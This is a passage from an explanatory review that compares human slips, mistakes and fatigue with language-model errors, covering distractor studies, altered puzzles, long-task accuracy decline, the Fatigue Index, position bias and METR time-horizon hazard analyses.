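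Without the passage, the models gave the right final answer 58.7 per cent of the time. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and by as much as 27.3 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points.

Reasoning raised accuracy but did not detectably reduce the loss. The 17 models that reason by default lost 11.4 points, the 16 that can reason but did not in this experiment lost 12.8, and the five with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. The differences between these groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Asking for an explanation also raised accuracy, by about 6 points, but did not reduce the loss.

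The answers looked much the same with the passage as without it. Akimitsu had another model grade each explained answer on several points:

| Explained answers | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

When the passage was added, correct answers and correct reasoning fell by almost the same amount, while the share of answers that followed from the reasoning hardly changed. The passage therefore led the models to a wrong solution, which they carried through as well as before. In the terms used for human error, these are mistakes rather than slips. But they aren't stable misconceptions, because the same models could often solve the problem without the passage.

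The bottom row may contain some slips. In about 14 per cent of the answers to the original problems, the final answer did not follow from the reasoning. This would happen if a model reasoned correctly and then wrote down the wrong result, but other faults could produce the same grade, and the study does not separate them. Whatever their cause, the passage added very few errors of this kind.

Akimitsu also asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10, in a separate request, without solving it. They rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier on average. The phrase "more confident" in the paper's title is based on this result, which is weak evidence because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and a rating of difficulty is not the same as confidence in an answer.

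The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems that a model had rated easiest, by 17.6 points on the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 points on the hardest. Part of this gap arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage is added. This was the case for 42 per cent of the hardest quarter but only 14 per cent of the easiest. When Akimitsu left these cases out, the trend became weaker and less certain.

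Akimitsu also reports that when misled, models without a reasoning mode tend to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers. This fits the finding that variance makes up more of the error when reasoning is long. But the effect is small. With the misleading passage, reasoning models changed their answer about one more time in every 13 sets of five attempts, and the models without a reasoning mode, of which there were only five, changed theirs about one less time in every 12 sets. Akimitsu also used a setting that always picks the most probable token, which removes most of the usual variation between repeated attempts. Some variation remains because of small differences in how the computation runs, and long reasoning probably gives these differences more chances to change the answer.

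No people took the test, so there is no way to tell whether they would lose fewer than 12 points. Some economics students would surely use an irrelevant figure too, especially since examiners rarely include unnecessary information.

### Changing a detail in a familiar puzzle

A famous puzzle that appears many times in a model's training text may be the closest equivalent to the habit that takes over in a capture error. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 such puzzles trivial with a small change to the text of each.

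In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all become the same colour. They cannot, but finding the reason takes some mathematics. The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

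All ten models did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3 to 19.6 per cent correct, o1 from 86.7 to 59.8, and o3, the most accurate on the trivial puzzles, from 87.6 to 74.2. The failures were not due only to an inability to solve such simple problems. The researchers rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new setting and the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model then did better, as these examples show:

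| Model (64 puzzles) | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The improvement resembles what would happen to Norman's driver on a road without his usual turning. It was smallest for o3, at about three puzzles out of 64, and on this subset o3 did no worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Two of the tested models' developers had no part in the rewording, but it may still suit models because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted it.

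In 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial versions, the researchers also found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzles. In 22 of these, o1 repeated the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer. In another six, it still reached the right answer. On the chameleon problem, for example, it correctly answered yes but used the argument from the original proof instead of simply pairing the purple and yellow chameleons.

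Some solutions did not mention that the puzzle had changed, which is close to a capture error. In the examples from Jang and colleagues, the solutions mentioned the change and then explained it away. The final answer may be the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to read the reasoning to tell them apart.

Unlike Malek and colleagues, Fascendini and colleagues tested people as well as models, in the study of altered riddles where the two groups failed in opposite directions. The altered riddles needed no trick, but models invented one on 49.7 per cent of them and people on 11.6 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer when a riddle needed one, while each of the other eight models invented a trick on more than a third of the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops in accuracy, so a model's general strength did not predict how well it avoided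 the familiar answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models did worse than people on altered puzzles. It tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were almost perfect on the originals, but often gave the stock solution to variants where it didn't work. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but didn't close the gap.

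These studies don't show whether a model wrongly gives the familiar answer every time or only occasionally. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model each riddle ten times, but their main results are averages over the attempts. A model that invents a trick in half its attempts at the altered riddles could be failing on the same riddles every time, which would be more like a fixed misreading, or failing on every riddle half the time, which would be more like a slip.

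### Typing errors and wrong words

People also make slips on tasks that involve almost no reasoning. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They made most of the words by changing the first consonant of a real one, as in "sottle" or "fomputer".

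Except for BERT, an older model that failed almost completely, the models were about as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English. People and models made some of the same errors, such as writing "sungi" instead of the regular "sunguses" as the plural of "sungus", apparently by analogy with words like "fungi". Overextending a rule in this way is closer to a novice's mistake than to a slip.

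Some people also typed "computer" for "fomputer", misspelled "mucumbers" as "macumber", or answered "more" or "yes" instead of giving a plural. The researchers found none of these errors in the models' English answers. The lack of substitutions is more surprising than the lack of typing errors, which people make because they have to use a keyboard. A system that favours frequent words might be expected to turn "fomputer" into "computer".

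The contrast is less clear than it looks. The researchers' list of model errors includes two misspelled Greek words, although they write that models made no typing errors in Greek either. The list also includes the Catalan word for "more", the same kind of irrelevant answer that people gave in English. Some people answered on phones, where autocorrect could have changed an invented word into a real one.

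The samples also differed greatly in size. In each language, 40 people gave 1,200 answers to 30 questions, while six models gave 180. If people made a certain slip in 1 per cent of their answers, they would make it about 12 times. At the same rate, the models would make it about twice, and there is about a 16 per cent chance that they would not make it at all (0.99¹⁸⁰). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that these models seldom make such slips, but not that they never do.

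Models can also make copying errors in logic problems. Malek and colleagues found that models miscopied formulas more easily when the same few symbols appeared in many places, because the parts then looked alike. People confuse similar objects too, as in Norman's example of someone putting the sugar-bowl lid on the coffee cup. Models also made errors when the symbols were random strings of 20 letters, which they tended to shorten to single letters. A person might well do the same to save effort.

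### Asking a model to look again

A person who slips can compare what they did with what they intended, but a model that rechecks its answer has only the text in its context, which may include the reasoning that led to the error. None of these experiments measured how many of their own wrong answers models corrected when asked to reconsider them. In the study by Do and colleagues, models switched to the right answer after almost any criticism, but the wrong answers were those of students the models were playing.

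Tan and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They asked four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The scores were 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied between attempts and 0.53 to 0.75 for errors that the model repeated. Varying errors were easier to detect for every model and on both sets of questions. People are similar in that they often notice slips but rarely notice a mal-rule, though the reason may be different. A model that spreads its probability over several answers has little confidence in any of them, and its judgement of its own answer may reflect that low confidence rather than a comparison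 of the answer with an intention.

The models in this test were small and did not use extended reasoning, so current models may judge their answers better. The test measured only whether a model could rate right answers above wrong ones. A model told to look again also has to decide whether to change its answer, and it can change a right answer to a wrong one.

Measuring how much the answers varied worked better for varying errors, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92. For repeated errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing, because these errors by definition do not vary. The researchers had more success when they gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small program to recognise errors from the second model's internal activity. Combining this signal with the same kind of signal from the first model improved the detection of repeated errors for all four models.

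## Experiments on decline over long tasks

The experiments above mostly tested models on single questions. A model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps, and someone who sees it go wrong near the end may conclude that it got tired. To show that its performance declined, a researcher has to find that later steps are more likely to fail than earlier ones. Long tasks would often fail even if the chance of error were the same at every step, because they have more steps.

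### Long tasks with a constant error rate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects an error. The chance of a faultless run of t steps is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a faultless run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, H is 0.693 / 0.01005, or 69 steps.

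| Accuracy per step | Steps at which a faultless run has even odds | Chance of a faultless run of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 82% |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | 98% |

In these runs, the model is no more likely to make an error on the last step than on the first. A bookkeeper who copies each figure with 99 per cent accuracy would also have about a 50 per cent chance of making at least one error in the first 69 figures, long before getting tired.

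Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in the length of task a model can finish. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one answer with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up only 120. If their error rates were constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540, so both would look almost perfect in a test of single steps.

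### Length and earlier errors

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total is 40 and the word stands for −15, the right reply is 25. A turn counts as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so an early error does not make every later turn count as wrong.

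The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy fell from turn to turn, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent would have produced the same result.

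As such a run goes on, the context gets longer and accumulates the model's own errors. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the length stayed the same. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

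Larger models handled long tasks better but still showed self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell when it did. The researchers suggest this happens because models are trained to continue text, and a history full of errors makes another error the likely continuation.

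Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, or the software may have helped by removing the reasoning from earlier turns.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as a single answer grew longer, even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same. Errors across the whole answer also had about twice as much influence on accuracy as errors in the last ten items.

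Sinha and colleagues contrast this decline with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. They did not test people, and human performance can improve or decline during a task. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), for example, simulates workers who first warm up and then tire. In the running-sum experiment, the error-free histories come closest to practice, because they show the model 99 correct answers. They did not raise its accuracy, although a model that starts out nearly perfect has little room to improve. A person would also still benefit from practice the next day, while the model would need the same examples in its context again.

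Reasoning does not protect models in every setting. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to the problem they had to solve, and told them to check each solution first. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 52 to 36 per cent, GPT-5's from 86 to 83 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96 to 94 per cent. The four sets contained only 60 problems in total, so the small drops could be due to chance. The researchers had also chosen problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and a wrong hint probably does the most damage on such problems.

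Most models still did worse when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong. In a puzzle where the solver must make 24 from four given numbers, their new solutions resembled the wrong one more than solutions they produced from scratch did. Cheng and colleagues compare this to anchoring, in which a figure continues to influence people's judgement after they learn that it is worthless. If the comparison is right, the models' behaviour resembles a bias that affects rested people as well as tired ones.

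One possible reason for the difference from the running-sum result is that a model adding numbers can ignore its earlier wrong totals and start again from the list of words, while a model checking a wrong solution must read it closely.

A model's reliability when its context contains no errors may also be a poor guide to its reliability after errors. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial reasoning problem hardly predicted its accuracy on the same problem after two wrong answers in the conversation (a correlation of 0.13), but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

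### Which parts of a task decline

A model can get worse at one part of a task while its performance on the other parts holds steady. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of a 400-step bookkeeping task separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy the code in capitals and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

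The model made no counting errors in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent of steps. Only its recognition of duplicates got worse. The chance of a first error in recognising duplicates was 0.19 per cent per step up to step 200 and 1.1 per cent per step after that.

The model did not become worse at spotting recent duplicates. It missed 7 of 120 codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps in the first half, and 4 of 100 in the second. Some late errors came from codes that returned after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late in a run. The rest were false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes in the first half to 39 in 3,740 in the second. Recognition also got worse in stretches where the model had not yet made any error, so self-conditioning is probably not the whole explanation, but the evidence for this is five late errors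 on each of two machines.

Sleep-deprived people show nearly the opposite pattern, since their performance drops most on the simplest tasks. The model's simplest task, adding one to a count, stayed accurate for 400 steps. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs.

In a further experiment, Serval replaced one count in the model's history with a number that was ten too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs, as one might expect when each count builds on the previous one. A reminder of the right count before each later message corrected it within two steps. One reminder at the right moment may be enough for a distracted expert, but it worked less well for the model. In a test with irrelevant text before every step, Serval gave a single reminder after the first error in the count. Of 15 such runs, five never returned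 to the right count and only four stayed correct to the end.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found the same drift towards false alarms in GPT-4.1. The model read 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then answered 1,960 questions in one continuous context, half about pairs it had read and half about new combinations of the same objects and locations. Between the first and last seventh of the questions, accuracy fell from 91.4 to 67.1 per cent. The model recognised slightly more of the original pairs, rising from 95.5 to 99.0 per cent, but it also wrongly accepted more of the new combinations, rising from 12.7 to 64.9 per cent.

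Mackworth's watchers, by contrast, missed more and more signals. In signal detection terms, GPT-4.1 became less able to tell old pairs from new ones and much more biased toward answering "old". It therefore missed fewer old pairs, and a count of misses alone would have suggested that it was improving. The tasks differ, though, because signals are rare in vigilance experiments, whereas half of these pairs were old. People, too, might accept more false combinations after a thousand questions.

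### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use the word "fatigue" for the decline of a model's text as it gets longer. They propose a Fatigue Index, which combines three signals from inside the model at each token:

- Attention to the prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The signal is the weight on the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
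- Drift. This is the distance between the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and its state at the end of the prompt.
- Entropy. This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is close to zero when one token is almost certain.

Fixed formulas turn each signal into a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalties rise when attention falls, when drift grows and when entropy leaves a "healthy" range of 3.8 to 5.0. The index is a weighted sum:

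index = 0.40 × attention penalty + 0.35 × entropy penalty + 0.25 × drift penalty

With penalties of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, it is 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.77.

The study covers nine open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and reports that the index predicts failure with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the main tests of prediction used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, which wrote at most 120 tokens at a time. "Failure" meant repetition, and the most repetitive quarter of texts counted as severe failures. The index had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 with repetition when the researchers measured both over the whole text, but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. The index therefore detects repetition in progress better than it forecasts it.

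The index was almost certain to track repetition because it includes entropy. When a text loops, the next token is easy to predict from the previous round, so entropy falls and the index rises. Entropy alone detected severe repetition with a score of 0.954, compared with 0.976 for the whole index. Attention has the largest weight in the index but scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that entropy and repetition overlap, and say that the index does not cover factual errors.

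Entropy can also be low for reasons unrelated to decline. Llama-2-13B-Chat often produced stock refusals, which are highly predictable, and the researchers call this "safety fatigue". But a model can give a stock refusal to the first question it receives.

Whether a model's entropy counts as healthy also depends on the range chosen. The nine models had average entropies between 0.31 and 3.59, all below the healthy range. An earlier system from the same group used a range of 1.5 to 3.0 (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026, *Chatsparent*). Falcon-7B-Instruct, which averaged 3.38, is below the first range but above the second.

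Neither paper compares a model with tired people or tests the effect of a pause, and the later one calls "cognitive fatigue" an "intentional analogy". The time course also looks unlike human fatigue. Drift starts at zero by definition and grows as soon as the model writes anything, and the index rises sharply within the first five tokens.

Every 50 tokens, the earlier system makes something like a fresh start by rebuilding the context from the prompt and the latest 128 tokens. On the one question the paper reports, this lowered the index only from 0.36 to 0.34, but the model wrote at most 120 tokens, so the reset removed none of its output. Adjusting the randomness of sampling to keep entropy near a target lowered the index further, to 0.31, as expected, since the index penalises low entropy.

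### Position in a long context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and others reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models perform best when the information they need is at the beginning or end of the context, a U-shaped curve like that of people recalling a list. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points when the document with the answer was in the middle.

The effect is much smaller in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and put the one containing the answer in five different positions. They used 500 questions in each language. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions for models answering without extended reasoning.

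| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

With 500 questions, chance could produce a gap of about two points. Most models still did slightly better at the beginning and end than in the middle, and the DeepSeek models' performance varied less by position when they reasoned before answering.

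Twenty documents are a short context by current standards. Every system tested in *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) did worse on information from the middle of histories longer than 400,000 tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that large models usually recall the end of a long text better than the beginning, but found a case of the reverse. The type of material may also matter. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in the instruction files of coding agents and detected no U-shape, though it could have missed a small one.

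In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 recognised every word in lists of 12, regardless of its position. This is weak evidence that the model differs from people. The test was too easy to reveal any effect of position, and it measured recognition, in which people's accuracy also varies less with position than it does in recall.

Even a clear U-shape would not be a sign of fatigue. The model receives all the documents at once and answers one question about them, so it has done no earlier work that could have tired it.

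### Elapsed time, rest and fresh contexts

Human fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake or working on a task. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) states that the vigilance decrement has "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". One experiment did find that a model's accuracy varied with the time of day and the day of the week. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. Scores showed no overall drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the ten-answer averages. Together the cycles moved the average by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

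Every request had a fresh context, so time on task cannot explain the cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to cheaper, less accurate ways of running a model when many people are using it. If so, a request sent at a quiet hour might get a better answer because fewer people were using the model, not because it had rested. The study used one problem and one model, and the explanation is unproven.

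The table compares each finding with the signs of human fatigue. None of the experiments tested the effect of a pause, so the third column is inferred from the fact that a pause changes neither the model's context nor its parameters.

| Finding | What it depends on | Would a pause help? | Effect of a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that follow earlier errors | Errors in the context | No | Removes them, along with the running total |
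| False alarms in recognition | Amount of earlier material | No | Removes them, along with the record of what came before |
| Rising Fatigue Index | Tokens written so far | No | Not tested |
| Weaker use of the middle | Position and length of the text | No | Helps if the new context is shorter |
| Daily and weekly cycles | Clock time | Perhaps, if demand falls | None, since each request already had one |

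In Helton and Russell's experiment, less than two minutes of rest restored the students' performance, and they still remembered the task when they resumed. Removing text from a model's context improves its performance at once, but the model loses the information in that text. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B keep only its most recent turns, and the fewer it kept, the longer it stayed accurate. This worked because the next total depends only on the last one. The same method would fail on the bookkeeping task, because the model could not recognise duplicates without the old codes.

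Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solution to a problem, but rose when it made independent attempts and the most common answer was chosen.

For longer work, a model can write notes before its context is cleared. In *PersonaMem-v3*, GPT-5.5 condensed long histories into notes of limited length. The notes kept 63.2 per cent of the relevant ideas with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 90.8 per cent with a limit of 8,192. Continuing from such notes is more like handing a job to a new worker than letting the old one rest. The new worker depends on the notes and will continue from any wrong total they contain.

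## Failures in recorded agent runs

Every step in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task was the same kind of work, so a fall in accuracy was easy to see. The steps in real jobs vary more. An agent repairing a program, for example, has to read the code, find the fault, change something and test the result. If it fails near the end, the reason may be that the last steps were harder.

Statisticians who study when things fail use the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Suppose 100 people start a long job and 10 make a fatal error in the first hour, a hazard rate of 10 per cent. The rate for the second hour depends on how many of the remaining 90 fail:

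- If 18 fail, the rate has risen to 20 per cent, as it would for workers who tire.
- If 9 fail, it is still 10 per cent, as it would be for workers who neither tire nor improve.
- If 3 fail, it has fallen to about 3 per cent, as it would for workers who settle in once they understand the job.

A rising error rate during a run doesn't prove fatigue, because the job may get harder or earlier errors may lead to later ones. But a flat or falling rate would be a good reason not to describe an agent as tired.

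### Time horizons

Most of this debate uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They had skilled professionals attempt most of them and used the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length, which ranged from about a second to 30 hours. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

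chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In a later fit to METR's data, GPT-5.2's horizon was about 17 hours.

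The curve compares different tasks. METR recorded whether each run succeeded, but not how the agent would have done on the first hour of an eight-hour task. Task length is also the time a human needs, so an agent may finish a "two-hour" task in a few minutes.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation of the curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He argued that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would happen if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

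The model also predicts that an agent's horizon for 80 per cent success should be 0.32 times its horizon for 50 per cent (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would therefore predict a success rate of about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours (0.5⁸), but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also warned that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

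In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. It can be written as

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

where κ, the shape, is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. The shape was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Every model's value was below 1, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant hazard in February 2026.

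The shape makes a large difference to tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon:

| Shape (κ) | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at the horizon | Success at four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

Taken at face value, the fits mean that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, more steeply for people than for agents, whereas a tiring worker's would rise. But METR's human data are a poor guide to how people's failure rate changes during a task. According to Kwa and colleagues, many people failed because they lacked the expertise, or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly boredom or an interruption. The payment scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or leave a task for one where they could expect to earn more. Such failures can happen on a task of any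 length, which would flatten the curve and lower the shape parameter.

### The same curve from a mix of tasks

Ord noted in 2025 that mixing tasks of different difficulty could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. In November 2026, Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.6. The hazard within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and measuring the curve more precisely would not show which.

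Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent's chance of failing stays at 10 per cent per hour on easy tasks and 50 per cent per hour on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
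| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The apparent hazard nearly halves even though the agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a given task. It falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, from 64 per cent at one hour to 91 per cent at four hours.

The same effect can hide a rising hazard. If the agent's chance of failing climbs from 5 to 8 per cent per hour on easy tasks and from 50 to 65 per cent on hard ones, the apparent hazard still falls from 27.5 per cent in the first hour to 14 per cent in the fourth, so the agent seems to improve while getting worse on every task.

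### What repeated runs add

METR ran each agent several times on the same task, and Zhao showed that the agreement between runs contains some of the missing information. In the example with constant hazards, two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed 36 per cent of the time (the average of 0.81² and 0.25²). One run of a four-hour task also succeeds 36 per cent of the time, because under a constant hazard, surviving the first two hours twice is as likely as surviving four hours once.

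If the hazard rises, the risk of failure is higher in hours three and four than in the first two, so one four-hour run is harder to complete than two separate two-hour runs. In the example with rising hazards, the chance that both two-hour runs succeed is 42 per cent, which matches a single task of about 3.6 hours instead of four. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than four hours.

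Zhao applied this test to five leading models in METR's first data release: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the hazard were constant, two runs would both succeed about as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Instead, the matching task was only 18 to 35 per cent longer, and at most 73 per cent longer at the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals. This suggests that the hazard rises on average for these models, the opposite of what the curves seemed to show.

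The second release gives weaker support. Zhao could compare runs launched at different times for only five leading models, and the interval excluded a constant hazard for three of them. When Zhao analyzed all pairs of runs but included only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the interval included a constant hazard for all ten leading models. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

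The finding of a rising hazard also depends on several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, the hazard will seem to rise. Comparing runs launched at different times reduces this risk but does not remove it.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
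- METR's choice of which tasks to run again did not depend on difficulty in a way that varied with length.
- METR's formula describes the overall success curve correctly.
- A four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for two more hours.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a four-hour task is usually a different job from a shorter one and may be more difficult for an agent from the start. In that case, Zhao's result would mean only that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need. Checking this would require testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths. Without such a test, we can't tell from METR's records whether an agent gets worse as it works, and the human curve has the same problem.

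### Why long tasks might be harder

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by someone who has worked at METR, lists possible reasons:

- Long tasks are less well defined and require judgement or taste.
- They need specialised knowledge that a model may lack.
- They take more steps, and each step carries some chance of failure.
- They take a model beyond the short tasks it mostly trained on, and its own errors build up in the context.
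- They require the model to manage time and resources, and to change strategy when one isn't working.

Of these explanations, only the build-up of text and errors clearly predicts that the same step becomes riskier later in a run. A lack of judgement or knowledge could doom a long task in the first minute. The essay's author doubts that missing knowledge explains much of METR's results, because models know the relevant fields well, and thinks people overlook the management of time and resources.

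Kwa and colleagues found some support for the idea that long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

### When errors enter a run

Several groups have read through runs to find the step where the trouble began. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models on tasks in a computer terminal. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

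In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. The command to enter the folder failed without an error message, and GPT-5 built the whole site in the wrong place. The problem became apparent at step 23, when another command reported that there was no project there. Someone who read only the end of the log might have concluded that GPT-5 became careless late in the job.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also found that the fault usually began early in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In the larger of their two collections, it typically entered 18 per cent of the way through. A language model identified where each fault began, but its choice was within one step of a previous human label in 59 per cent of the runs.

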